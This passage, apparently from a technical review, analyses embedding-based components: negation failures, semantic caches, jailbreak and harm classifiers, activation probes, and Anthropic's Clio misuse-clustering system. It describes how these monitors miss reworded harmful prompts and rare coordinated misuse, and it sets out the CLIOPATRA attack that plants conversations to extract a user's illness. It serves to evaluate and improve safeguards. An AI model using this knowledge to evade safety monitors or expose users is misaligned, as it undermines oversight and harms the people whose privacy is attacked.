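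This balanced design also corrected an error in the audit. With wording held equal, reversals moved the embedding more than paraphrases did in 29 of 36 comparisons. An earlier comparison had shown reversals moving it less in all 180 cases, which made the encoders look insensitive to meaning, but those reversals shared far more words with the originals than the paraphrases did.

A good encoder is still not enough to make a good gate, because real texts are not balanced in this way. The best thresholds for closely worded and distantly worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, and a gate with one fixed threshold cannot adjust for this. At five thresholds taken from real tools, no encoder had a balanced accuracy above 0.70, and the median was 0.525. At default settings, LlamaIndex's grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder, and LangChain's filter dropped the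 disagreeing document 20% to 90% of the time.

The software tests for the four components that Frias checked included no texts that shared wording but differed in meaning, so they could not have revealed the problem. The audit has only ten pairs for each combination of task, wording and meaning, and it covers only one deployed system from end to end. Only one person labelled the pairs, and a language model wrote the texts in a narrow style.

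In a much larger study of semantic caches, *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) replayed about 210,000 requests and found many wrong matches in more ordinary text. At a threshold of 0.80, the cache returned a wrong answer to 11.4% of chatbot requests and 34.3% of search queries. At 0.97, the error rates were about 5%, but the cache could answer only 28% of the search queries. Some errors come from pairs that involve no negation, such as pausing and cancelling a subscription. A human check found that some supposedly wrong matches were acceptable, so the true error rates are probably lower.

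### Negation in search, and the newest encoders

NevIR, a benchmark for negation in search, has pairs of documents that are nearly identical except for a negation, with one query for each document. A model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random ranking would score 25%, but a model that ignores negation tends to rank the same document first both times and so score close to zero.

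*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) found that most embedding models scored below 25%. The widely used all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 8.1% and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 22.6%. GritLM-7B scored highest among the embedding models, at 39.0%. Models that read the query and document together did better. A small reranker from Jina AI scored 65.2% and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 77.3%.

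A study of biomedical search seems to provide further evidence against embeddings. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) built systems to find research abstracts that contradict a claim. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first result is always correct and 0.5 if the first correct result is always second. One embedding-based system scored only 0.023, which they attribute in the paper's abstract to vectors that could not distinguish negation.

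The paper's other results don't support that explanation. A different embedding-based system scored 0.766, and a similar system built on BM25 keyword search scored 0.750. Both kept only sentences with a typical negation phrase, such as "no evidence of", before a language model looked for contradictions. Plain BM25 without this filter scored 0.109, so the filter mattered far more than the choice between keyword search and embeddings. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a complicated scoring formula harmed the worst system.

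CoverageBench-Negate, published in November 2026, tests more recent encoders. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit documents to support the opposite of the original claim. For example, a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" was changed to say that it often remains elevated. The benchmark has about 63,000 such pairs, and the table shows how often each retriever scored the original document higher.

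| Retriever | Under 2% of the text edited | Over 25% edited | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 83.9% | 61.4% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 58.1% | 60.5% | 56.0% |
| jina-embeddings-v5-text-small | 56.3% | 55.2% | 52.2% |

Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 separates the two versions much better. But the queries ask about a general topic, so both versions can be relevant and the original isn't necessarily the better result. BM25 doesn't represent negation, and it probably ranks the original higher because the edit removed words that matched the query. On NevIR, where the right document depends on the query, the word-based method TF-IDF scored only 2.0%.

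Even so, an edit that reversed a claim hardly changed the two encoders' scores, so the newest encoders with published results still have trouble with negation, at least in long documents. Results on short sentences are better. In Cao's tests, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct picked the correct paraphrase from three candidates, some with negations and antonyms, 81.8% of the time, but it scored 19.0% on NevIR. The encoders that Frias names in the audit of gates date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might do better on the audit's matched pairs.

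### Retraining or adjusting the embedding

Contrastive training can teach an encoder about negation if developers supply negated sentences as non-matches. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences. They then trained all-mpnet-base-v2 on triples, each containing an original sentence, its hedged version as a match and its negated version as a non-match. Before this training, "Global warming is real" had a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 to a sentence expressing no doubt that warming is real. Afterwards the scores were 0.39 and 0.85, so a threshold between them would reject the first sentence and accept the second.

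Cao left the encoder unchanged and adjusted its vectors instead. For every position k in the vector, Cao calculated how much more it adds to a paraphrase's cosine similarity than to a negation's, on average. If v̄ₖ is this difference, the position's weight is

wₖ = exp(a v̄ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(a v̄ᵢ)

where a larger a gives more weight to the positions that best detect negation.

The table shows the gains from these and two other methods, along with their effects on other tasks. The search and clustering scores for contrastive triples come from MTEB, a large collection of tests for embedding models.

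| Method | Result on negation | Effect on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive triples (Truong and colleagues) | NevIR: 8.1% to 40.6% | Search: 43.1 to 35.8; clustering: 43.7 to 36.9 |
| Re-weighting (Cao) | Paraphrase preferred to negation: 77.3% to 81.9% | Correlation with human similarity ratings: 86.6 to 85.7 |
| Training on NevIR (van den Elsen and colleagues) | NevIR: 11.1% to 50.1% | Mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO: only 0.06 after training |
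| Training on term definitions (*Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, 2026) | AUROC for negation: 0.98 after training | Recall at 10 for paraphrases: 70.4% to 65.6% |

Some loss in search performance is expected, because a good search engine also returns texts that contradict the query. Stopping the NevIR training earlier reduced the loss, giving 0.20 on MS MARCO with almost the same NevIR score. But embedding models trained on NevIR did not improve on another benchmark, whose queries exclude something. Re-weighting does the least harm, since developers can keep the original vectors for other tasks, but its gain on simple negation is also small.

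*NSFL* (2026) adjusts the search score without any retraining. If S is the usual score, q the plain query, q′ its negated form and d a document, the new score is

2S(q′, d) − S(q, d)

Suppose document A scores 0.85 for the plain query and 0.82 for the negated one, while document B scores 0.78 and 0.81. Ordinary search ranks A first for the negated query. The method changes the scores for that query to 0.79 for A and 0.84 for B, so B moves to the top. It raised NevIR scores by 19% to 25%, but it needs a plain version of every negated query.

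### Adding a separate check

Developers can also use the embedding only to find candidates and have another component check them. Simple rules catch some errors. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes a system that merges facts with a similarity above 0.95. Because "A is B" and "A is not B" could pass this threshold, the system also has rules that compare negations and numbers. *MELD* (2026) proposes a method for combining agents' memories that requires two notes to be similar and not contradict each other.

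An entailment model is a more general check. It reads two texts together and judges whether one follows from or contradicts the other. It did not solve the problem in Frias's audit, where its AUROC was 0.83 on the first set of rewrites but 0.53 on a second set written in a separate session. The second set had only ten faithful rewrites, and the uncertainty range of 0.36 to 0.71 is too wide to rule out a useful model. Two other repairs also failed on the second set. Switching to the mxbai encoder gave an AUROC of 0.43, and a gate that accounted for word overlap fell from 0.75 to 0.53.

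The accuracy of these models can depend heavily on subject matter. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* that a general entailment model was right 27.0% of the time on a medical entailment test, compared with 89.8% for a checker they had trained for biomedical text.

A language model can also do the checking. In tests by Truong and colleagues, Llama-3-8B scored 74.0% on NevIR without extra training. Training an adapter, a small set of added weights, on their negation and hedging examples raised the score to 78.1%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 67.1%.

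Semantic caches provide the best evidence that a separate check can be worth adding. Xin and Abouelseoud added a small model that reads the new question with the stored answer whenever the similarity falls in an uncertain range. Without further training, the model made the cache worse on search queries. After training on examples from the same kind of traffic, it beat a simple threshold at all 18 settings tested, across three datasets. At the same error rate, the share of requests the cache could answer rose by up to 6.9 percentage points for chatbot requests and 2.3 points for search queries. The check added an estimated 9 to 19 milliseconds per request on average. On several years of real customer-support traffic, however, the share of correct matches changed over time, and training on older examples made the checker worse.

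## Safety classifiers built on embeddings

A classifier head, unlike a similarity gate, can learn which parts of an embedding matter for a particular task. Some developers use a classifier head to screen prompts for harmful requests before a language model answers them. The head, trained on labelled prompts, turns each prompt's embedding into a harm score, and the filter blocks any prompt whose score reaches a threshold.

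A common head is logistic regression, which gives an embedding x the score

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The embedding model stays frozen, so for an embedding of 384 numbers, training adjusts only 385 values. The score p lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the chance that the prompt is harmful. At a threshold of 0.25, the filter blocks some prompts with an estimated 75% chance of being harmless. A developer might accept this if a missed attack would do more damage than a wrongly refused question.

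### Reflex-Guard

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this kind built on BGE-small, an embedding model with 33 million parameters. The team trained seven heads on 13,000 harmful prompts from an Anthropic collection and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. Embedding a prompt took about 35 milliseconds on a modest graphics chip, and the fastest heads added less than 3 milliseconds. The paper lists 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a Meta language model trained to classify unsafe text, but that figure comes from earlier work on different hardware.

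With a threshold of 0.25, logistic regression caught 94.7% of the harmful test prompts. Ahmed and colleagues give its false-alarm rate as 5.4%, but their other figures imply about 6.9%. The reported accuracy of 94.0% means about 274 errors on 4,568 test prompts. About 136 of those are missed harmful prompts, which leaves about 138 false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts. They also report that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, apparently with a different classifier head. That head would have had no false alarms at the 0.25 threshold, yet its reported precision implies more than 100.

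The test set may also make the filter look better than it is. Its harmless prompts come from the same source as those used in training, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on other traffic. Of the 2,568 harmful test prompts, 1,600 are variants of 415 originals. Results also vary widely by type of attack, which the average doesn't show. In a separate test, the filter caught every prompt from two types and none of the 60 from a third.

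### When harmful prompts are rare

More than half of Reflex-Guard's test prompts are harmful, but in ordinary use the share is probably far smaller. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the filter catches 95% of those, which is close to Reflex-Guard's result, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful prompts in every 100,000. It would also flag 5.4% of the 99,900 harmless prompts, or about 5,395. Only 1.7% of the roughly 5,490 flagged prompts would be harmful.

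In general, if h is the share of prompts that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

In this example, catching every harmful prompt would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1.8%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 8.7%. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could flag only about 1 in 1,050 harmless prompts.

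The effect of false alarms depends on what happens to flagged prompts. A filter that blocks them all would refuse about one harmless question in 18. If the filter instead passes them to a slower and more accurate checker, the checker has to read only 5.5% of the traffic. Ahmed and colleagues similarly recommend sending prompts that score near the threshold to a person or a language model. A checker that receives only flagged prompts can correct the filter's false alarms but not its misses.

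### One design, very different miss rates

NVIDIA already offers a filter with this design. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2024) describes the research behind it. The two NVIDIA researchers collected 1,580 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a language model's safety training) and 15,505 other prompts, embedded them with several frozen models, and trained various heads on 80% of the data. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, usually worked best. The table shows its error rates with two of the embedding models, Snowflake's Arctic Embed M Long and NVIDIA's own NV-EmbedQA.

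| Test set | Arctic: false alarms | Arctic: jailbreaks missed | NV-EmbedQA: false alarms | NV-EmbedQA: jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the same data | 0.9% | 21.9% | 0.9% | 23.8% |
| ToxicChat | 0.2% | 81.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% |
| JailbreakHub | 0.4% | 4.4% | 14.3% | 0.3% |

With Arctic, false alarms stayed below 1% on all three sets, but the share of missed jailbreaks ranged from 4% to 81%. The 4%, on JailbreakHub, may be too low because that set and most of the training data come from the same earlier study and could overlap. On ToxicChat, PromptGuard, a Meta classifier trained end to end, missed only 18.7% of jailbreaks, with a false-alarm rate of 2.0%.

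A developer who tested only on the held-out data would have seen almost no difference between the two encoders. On the other sets, NV-EmbedQA led to fewer misses and more false alarms. Each head used a single cut-off, so we can't tell from these figures whether one encoder separates jailbreaks better or one cut-off is just stricter than the other. A comparison at the same false-alarm rate would settle this.

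According to NVIDIA's documentation, its jailbreak-detection service uses a random forest trained on embeddings from Arctic Embed M Long, a model related to the encoder used to build FineWeb-Edu. NVIDIA's model card describes the classifier as "ready for commercial use".

Developers can also train the encoder itself to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which makes the head matter less. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) did this with contrastive training, then classified prompts by their distance from representative points for each class. This was less accurate than adding a trained head by 0.3 percentage points on two benchmarks and 1.8 points on a third. But the encoder then has to be trained for this task, whereas a frozen one can serve several purposes.

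### Familiar prompts and reworded ones

A language model produces activations whenever it reads a prompt, so a small classifier trained on them, called a probe, adds very little computation. If a large model's activations contain more information about harm than a small encoder's vector, probes should detect more harm. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested this on 15 open language models of up to 32 billion parameters from four developers.

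One study trained linear and small neural-network probes on activations from the last token of the user's request, and trained the same two kinds of classifier on embeddings from all-mpnet-base-v2. Both sets used the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, so any difference in results between them comes from the vectors, not from the classifier type or the labels. A third text-based classifier used TF-IDF, which counts words and pairs of adjacent words and gives rare ones more weight.

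The comparison includes three other detectors. Latent Guard, an earlier method, checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 is a separate safety classifier from Meta, which the team used without further training. The third detector is each language model's own refusal, which the team identified by phrases such as apologies in its reply.

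Nearly every method worked on 600 held-out prompts from familiar sources. The embedding classifiers had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, the word-count classifiers 0.96 to 0.98, and the probes and Llama Guard 3 at least 0.998. Mishra and colleagues then used 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts whose wording they or earlier researchers had changed to suggest the wrong answer.

Any detector can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts overall, so the team compared the detectors at the same false-alarm rate. For each language model, they set every detector's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as that model refused. The median false-alarm rate was 4.5%. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

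| Detector | AUROC on reworded prompts | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Embedding, logistic regression | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Embedding, neural network | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Neural-network probe | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |

The embedding classifiers scored near-perfectly on familiar data but caught about a third of the reworded harmful prompts, roughly as many as the language models refused without any filter. These prompts were meant to be hard, so the result does not estimate the share of harmful prompts the classifiers would catch in everyday traffic. The thresholds also depend on only about 24 flagged harmless prompts per model, so small differences in the last column are unreliable.

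Thresholds set on familiar prompts also worked poorly on reworded ones. Mishra and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged about 1% of familiar harmless prompts. At those thresholds, the linear probe flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts and Llama Guard 3 flagged 37%. They don't give this figure for the embedding classifiers, but Reflex-Guard's 5.4% also comes from familiar harmless prompts, so it could also rise on reworded ones.

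The prompts' wording contains more information than any of these detectors used. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, reads the prompt along with a written definition of harm. It caught 66.8% of harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rates, with an AUROC of 0.90. TypeSafe hasn't published the model's size or training data, so Jev may have trained on some of the public prompts. Each check also requires a call to an outside service, so Jev lacks much of the advantage of a small local filter.

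### Where embeddings match activation probes

The embeddings and the probes performed about equally well. Overall, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.015 higher than the corresponding embedding classifier's, but the probe was clearly better for only 3 of the 15 language models, and the embedding classifier was clearly better for one. The neural-network versions of the two methods performed almost identically. With 500 training examples per class instead of 2,000, the best activation-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.77 and the embedding classifier reached 0.80. A small encoder is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who has few labels or no access to a model's activations.

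The embeddings did worse than the linear probe on one of the three groups of reworded harmful prompts. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher on that group, with a clear advantage in all 15 models. The probe needed the full 2,000 examples per class for this.

They also did worse on harmless requests with alarming words, such as one for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". When the team set thresholds using only these harmless prompts, the linear probe's detection rate for harmful prompts was 47 percentage points above the models' refusal rate, while the rate for the embedding classifier with a neural network was only 3 points above it. The heads had trained on the same examples, including many harmless prompts of this kind, so the embedding probably lacks some of the information or makes it harder for a small head to use. At that threshold, however, the probe also flagged 59% of another group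 of harmless prompts, while the language models refused only 4% of that group.

Probes can catch more if they use the activations just before the model begins its reply. Using those activations, Latent Guard caught 43.9% of the harmful prompts, more than any text-based classifier in the table. The researchers then compared its scores on prompts that one language model refused and another answered. The score for each model tended to match whether that model refused, which suggests that Latent Guard was mostly detecting a coming refusal. Much of its apparent gain also came from refusals and partial answers that the phrase matching had missed. In a sample of 135 replies counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

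A monitor that copies the model's decision is a poor check on that decision. An embedding classifier doesn't receive the model's activations, so its decision can differ from the model's. Even if the classifier and the model catch the same number of harmful prompts, they may catch different ones, so using both could catch more than either does alone.

### Does a one-degree change break a classifier?

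A classifier head is suited only to the encoder that produced its training vectors. NVIDIA's model card requires input from the matching embedding model. If a developer updates the encoder, the same text may get a different vector, and the head may no longer work.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that a tiny change in embeddings can break a safety classifier. They trained a logistic regression classifier to recognise toxic comments from news sites, then altered the embeddings without retraining it. A change they describe as about one degree reduced its AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The classifier still assigned at least 80% confidence to 72% of its wrong answers. They conclude that developers must retrain such classifiers with every model update.

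The published formula describes a much larger change than one degree. The researchers scaled each embedding to length 1, added a random number with standard deviation σ to each of its d coordinates, and scaled the result back to length 1. The typical length of the added noise is therefore

σ√d

With σ at 0.02, this is 0.60 for the vectors with 896 numbers and 0.64 for those with 1,024. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to the original vector, so the angle of the change is

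arctan(0.60) ≈ 31° or arctan(0.64) ≈ 33°

One degree would be about right if the whole noise vector had a length of 0.02. A σ of about 0.0006 would turn an 896-dimensional embedding by one degree. The paper also reports that noise with σ below 0.01 lowered AUROC by less than 5%. Such noise turns the embedding by up to about 17 degrees, so by these figures the classifier was fairly robust.

The result is hard to explain even for a change of 31 degrees, because random noise should degrade a linear head gradually. If the scores in each class are roughly normally distributed and noise of 0.01 lowers AUROC by at most 5 points, noise of 0.02 should still leave AUROC above 0.70.

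Sahoo and colleagues also tried adding the same small vector to every embedding. This should shift all the scores by almost the same amount, leaving their ranking and the AUROC nearly unchanged, but they report that performance again fell to roughly chance. An error in processing the altered vectors seems a more likely cause than a general weakness of embeddings.

The team simulated all the changes and did not test a real model update. They acknowledge that their noise may not resemble a real update and list the size of real changes among the unknowns. They also claim that instruction training makes harm harder to detect, but they compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with an instruction-trained one of 4 billion, so the difference in size could explain the result.

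The vectors in this study came from the language models themselves. A separate, frozen encoder stays the same when a company updates its chatbot, so this kind of drift is a greater concern for probes. It would affect an embedding classifier if the developer replaced the encoder. The developer could test for this directly by embedding the same labelled prompts with the old and new encoders and applying the old head to both sets of vectors. Prompts can also change over time, and freezing the encoder doesn't protect the classifier against that.

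### Choosing an encoder for AgentAuditor

AgentAuditor, the safety judge described at the start, uses embeddings to select past cases for a language model to read, rather than to produce a score. Luo and colleagues compared four encoders in this role on R-Judge, a set of 564 agent records, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the judge.

| Encoder | Parameters | Numbers per vector | Accuracy |
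|---|---|---|---|
| None (no past cases) | – | – | 81.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 22 million | 384 | 88.1% |
| Nomic-Embed-Text-v1.5 | 137 million | 384 | 91.7% |
| Nomic-Embed-Text-v1.5 | 137 million | 512 | 96.1% |
| Nomic-Embed-Text-v1.5 | 137 million | 768 | 93.6% |
| Stella-en-1.5B-v5 | 1.5 billion | 512 | 96.3% |
| Stella-en-1.5B-v5 | 1.5 billion | 4,096 | 91.1% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 7 billion | 4,096 | 91.0% |

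Every encoder helped, but the largest did slightly worse than Nomic's model with vectors of the same length as MiniLM's. The two best results differ by about one record. Luo and colleagues conclude that vector length matters more than model size, but accuracy doesn't rise steadily with length, since Nomic's model did better with 512 numbers than with either 384 or 768. Some of these differences may be chance, because the tool keeps only 24 reference cases for this test set, and a small change in the vectors can change which ones it keeps. The headline accuracy of 96.1% is probably somewhat optimistic, because it comes from one of the best settings in this comparison, on the same test set.

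The search clearly affects accuracy. With three randomly chosen past cases, accuracy was 82.8%, barely higher than with no past cases. It was 91.3% with the cases that the search ranked fourth to sixth, and 96.1% with the top three.

Other parts of the system mattered as much as the encoder. When the team replaced its clustering method with k-means, a standard alternative, accuracy fell to 87.0% with the same embedding model. When they deliberately gave 6 of the 24 reference cases the wrong safety label, accuracy fell to 83.3%, lower than with any of the four encoders. With half the labels wrong, the tool did worse than the language model alone. A developer with limited time might gain more from checking the 24 labels than from testing another encoder.

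Even at its reported accuracy, AgentAuditor would produce mostly false alarms if unsafe behaviour were rare. Its published precision and recall imply about 11 false alarms among the 266 safe records in R-Judge, a rate of about 4%. If 1 agent session in 1,000 were unsafe, only about 2 in 100 alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate could be lower for routine sessions, which may be easier to judge than R-Judge's records. But it would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real.

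## Clio: grouping user conversations to find misuse

Anthropic built Clio to group similar conversations and find misuse that a safety classifier judging one prompt at a time would miss. Such a classifier can't detect misuse that only becomes visible across many accounts, and it depends on labelled examples, which don't exist for kinds of misuse nobody expected. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system in unusual detail and names its embedding model. Anthropic still uses Clio, now called Anthropic Insights.

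### From conversation to named cluster

A small language model, Claude 3 Haiku, first reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants overall. The answer is a summary of at most two sentences. The model is instructed to write in English and leave out names and other identifying details.

The embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, receives only this summary and converts it into a vector of 768 numbers. The model scored 8.1% on NevIR, the test of negation in search. K-means then sorts the vectors into clusters. Tamkin and colleagues adjust the number of clusters, k, to the sample size, but they keep the values secret. Someone who knew them could work out how much coordinated activity would be too little to form its own cluster.

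A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, so that the name reflects what sets the cluster apart. Because a run can produce thousands of clusters, Clio also embeds their names and descriptions with the same encoder, and Claude arranges them under broader headings. Analysts can browse the result as a tree or a map.

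For general research, Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model then removes any cluster whose description contains private information. Anthropic's safety team skips both steps, and its authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for the summaries. The estimate covers only the calls to Claude, not the embedding.

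### How Anthropic tested it

For the main test, the team chose 20 broad categories and had Claude write 19,476 conversations on them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered these without access to the categories. Claude then assigned each cluster to the best-fitting category. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Accuracy ranged from 92.7% for Georgian to 95.4% for English. This is good evidence about Claude's summaries but almost none about how the encoder handles Georgian, because the encoder received only English text.

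On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful or unethical topics, accuracy fell to 84%. This figure is more relevant to a safety team, though Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's reluctance to write about such topics lowered the quality of both the test conversations and the summaries. Some categories also overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

People also checked parts of the system on real conversations, half drawn at random and half from those that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged.

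| Accuracy according to reviewers | Random conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster names | 99% | 96% |
| Names of broader headings | 95% | 99% |

On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

These results show that the whole system sorts common topics well, but the task was fairly easy for the encoder. The 20 categories averaged about 970 conversations each, so the test doesn't show whether Clio can separate five unusual conversations from thousands of ordinary ones. The reviewers checked whether the conversations in a cluster belonged together, not whether similar ones had been put in other clusters. Tamkin and colleagues also report no comparison with another encoder. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that the published accuracy figures apply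 only to clusters based on topic, not to questions where Claude judges a user's emotions or its own behaviour.

### Spam networks, elections and classifier errors

Clio grouped a large number of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, sent from many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but when staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. Another cluster led them to a network of accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues say that several of the operations they found used formats that simple text matching would have missed. Staff review suspicious clusters before acting, and Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts based on a cluster.

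The team also used Clio to look for unexpected uses after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections. For the elections, Claude first picked out conversations related to US politics, and Clio clustered only those. Anthropic's rules prohibited ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, and this made up most of the election-related activity it removed.

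Clio can also help find errors in other classifiers. The team had Claude rate a sample of 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 by how concerning they were. They compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed pointed to likely errors. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it can't expose a mistake that Claude and the classifiers both make.

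These cases show that the method can find real misuse, but how much it misses is unclear because nobody knows how many similar operations were in the same data.

### What a cluster can hide

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. The arithmetic of k-means helps explain why. The algorithm tries to minimise the total squared distance between the vectors and the centres of their clusters. Splitting a cluster into parts with n and m members, whose centres are a distance d apart, lowers that total by

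n m d² / (n + m)

Suppose five conversations about a rare kind of misuse lie at a distance of 1 from 1,000 ordinary ones. Giving the five their own cluster lowers the total squared distance to cluster centres by about 5, while splitting the 1,000 into two halves 0.2 apart lowers it by 10. If k allows only one more cluster, the total is lower when the ordinary conversations are split and the rare ones are left among them. K-means doesn't always find the lowest total, but minimizing it favours large groups.

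The cluster's name probably wouldn't reveal the five conversations either. A random sample of 50 summaries from all 1,005 has about a 23% chance of including any of them, and the naming model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries. Even if Claude rated each of the five at 5 for concern and all the others at 1, the cluster's average would be only 1.02. Staff could still find them from their individual ratings, which don't depend on the embedding. Screening the sample first, as Anthropic did for the elections, also helps by making the rare conversations a larger share of what remains.

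The encoder affects this problem because it determines the distances between summaries. If a request to recognise phishing emails and a request to write them get similar vectors, even a large k may not separate them. Researchers could test this directly by adding small, known sets of harmful conversations to a large sample, clustering the same summaries with several encoders, and counting how many sets get their own cluster with each encoder.

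A better encoder can't restore details missing from the summary. If two harassment campaigns target different people, their summaries may be the same if names are left out. The reviewers also found that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests, though Claude tended to keep the more harmful ones. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster.

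Outside researchers can't see behaviour too rare to meet the minimum cluster size, but the safety team can. Anthropic now merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities. It plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will protect privacy better but give outside researchers less information about rare misuse.

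Clusters can exaggerate harm as well as hide it. Anthropic warns that cluster names tend to emphasise the most worrying members, partly because its prompts slightly favour names that describe harmful behaviour. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends measuring how common something is by having Claude sort conversations into fixed categories, then using the clusters to explore what each category contains.

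### Can the clusters expose users?

Clio is meant to let analysts learn from conversations without reading them, so a cluster description that reveals someone's private information would defeat much of its purpose. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a simpler system on 3,000 synthetic conversations, many of which contained planted strings such as invented email addresses. When the system described clusters by quoting examples, it exposed planted strings in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them. Removing recognisable identifiers and publishing only clusters of at least 25 conversations stopped the leaks, but cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

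Mehta attributes the leaks to the quoting, not the clustering. The system also used TF-IDF word counts instead of an embedding model. The result is therefore weak evidence about Clio, which writes new descriptions from summaries that are supposed to omit such details.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio. It assumes that the attacker knows a few facts about someone and can add conversations to the sample that are likely to join that person's cluster. The attacker then tries to learn the person's illness from the cluster's published description. The paper's headline result, a success rate of up to 65% with nearly 100% precision, came from tests with Qwen models. With Claude models, the attacker could confidently name the illness for 17% of the synthetic patients, and was right every time. When the sample grew to 100,000 conversations,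 the share fell to 2%, even though the attacker knew more about each patient.

Clio's privacy check did not help. Across four families of models, it passed all 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted an illness.

This attack works only because the encoder places similar summaries close together, as it is meant to, so a more precise encoder could make the attack easier. Annamalai and colleagues used all-mpnet-base-v2 throughout, and the planted conversations joined the target's cluster 43% of the time with Claude's summaries and 89% with Qwen's. Much of that difference probably comes from the summaries, since symptoms appeared in 27% of Claude's and 92% of Qwen's. The attack does not recover text from the vectors, which stay on Anthropic's servers.

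Anthropic considers such an attack impractical, because the attacker would have to plant conversations before knowing the study's question or dates, and enough of them would have to end up in the random sample. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from a set of clusters prepared for publication, and they could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not test an attacker who can plant conversations. The fall to 2% supports Anthropic's view that the risk to any one user is small, but the audit doesn't rule out the attack.

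Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a similar system with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. If x and x′ are two sets of conversations that differ by only one conversation, M is the system and E is any set of possible outputs, then

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

When ε and δ are small, adding or removing one conversation hardly changes what the system is likely to publish. Urania achieves this by adding random noise to the clustering, the cluster sizes and the choice of keywords for each description.

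The privacy guarantee makes Urania miss topics. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those of a simplified Clio that used the same encoder. When they lowered ε from 10 to 2 for the clustering step, and also lowered it for keywords, the share of topics that Urania recovered fell from 72% to 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. They attribute much of the loss to the private version of k-means, which puts many centres far from the data, so a better encoder alone probably wouldn't fix it.

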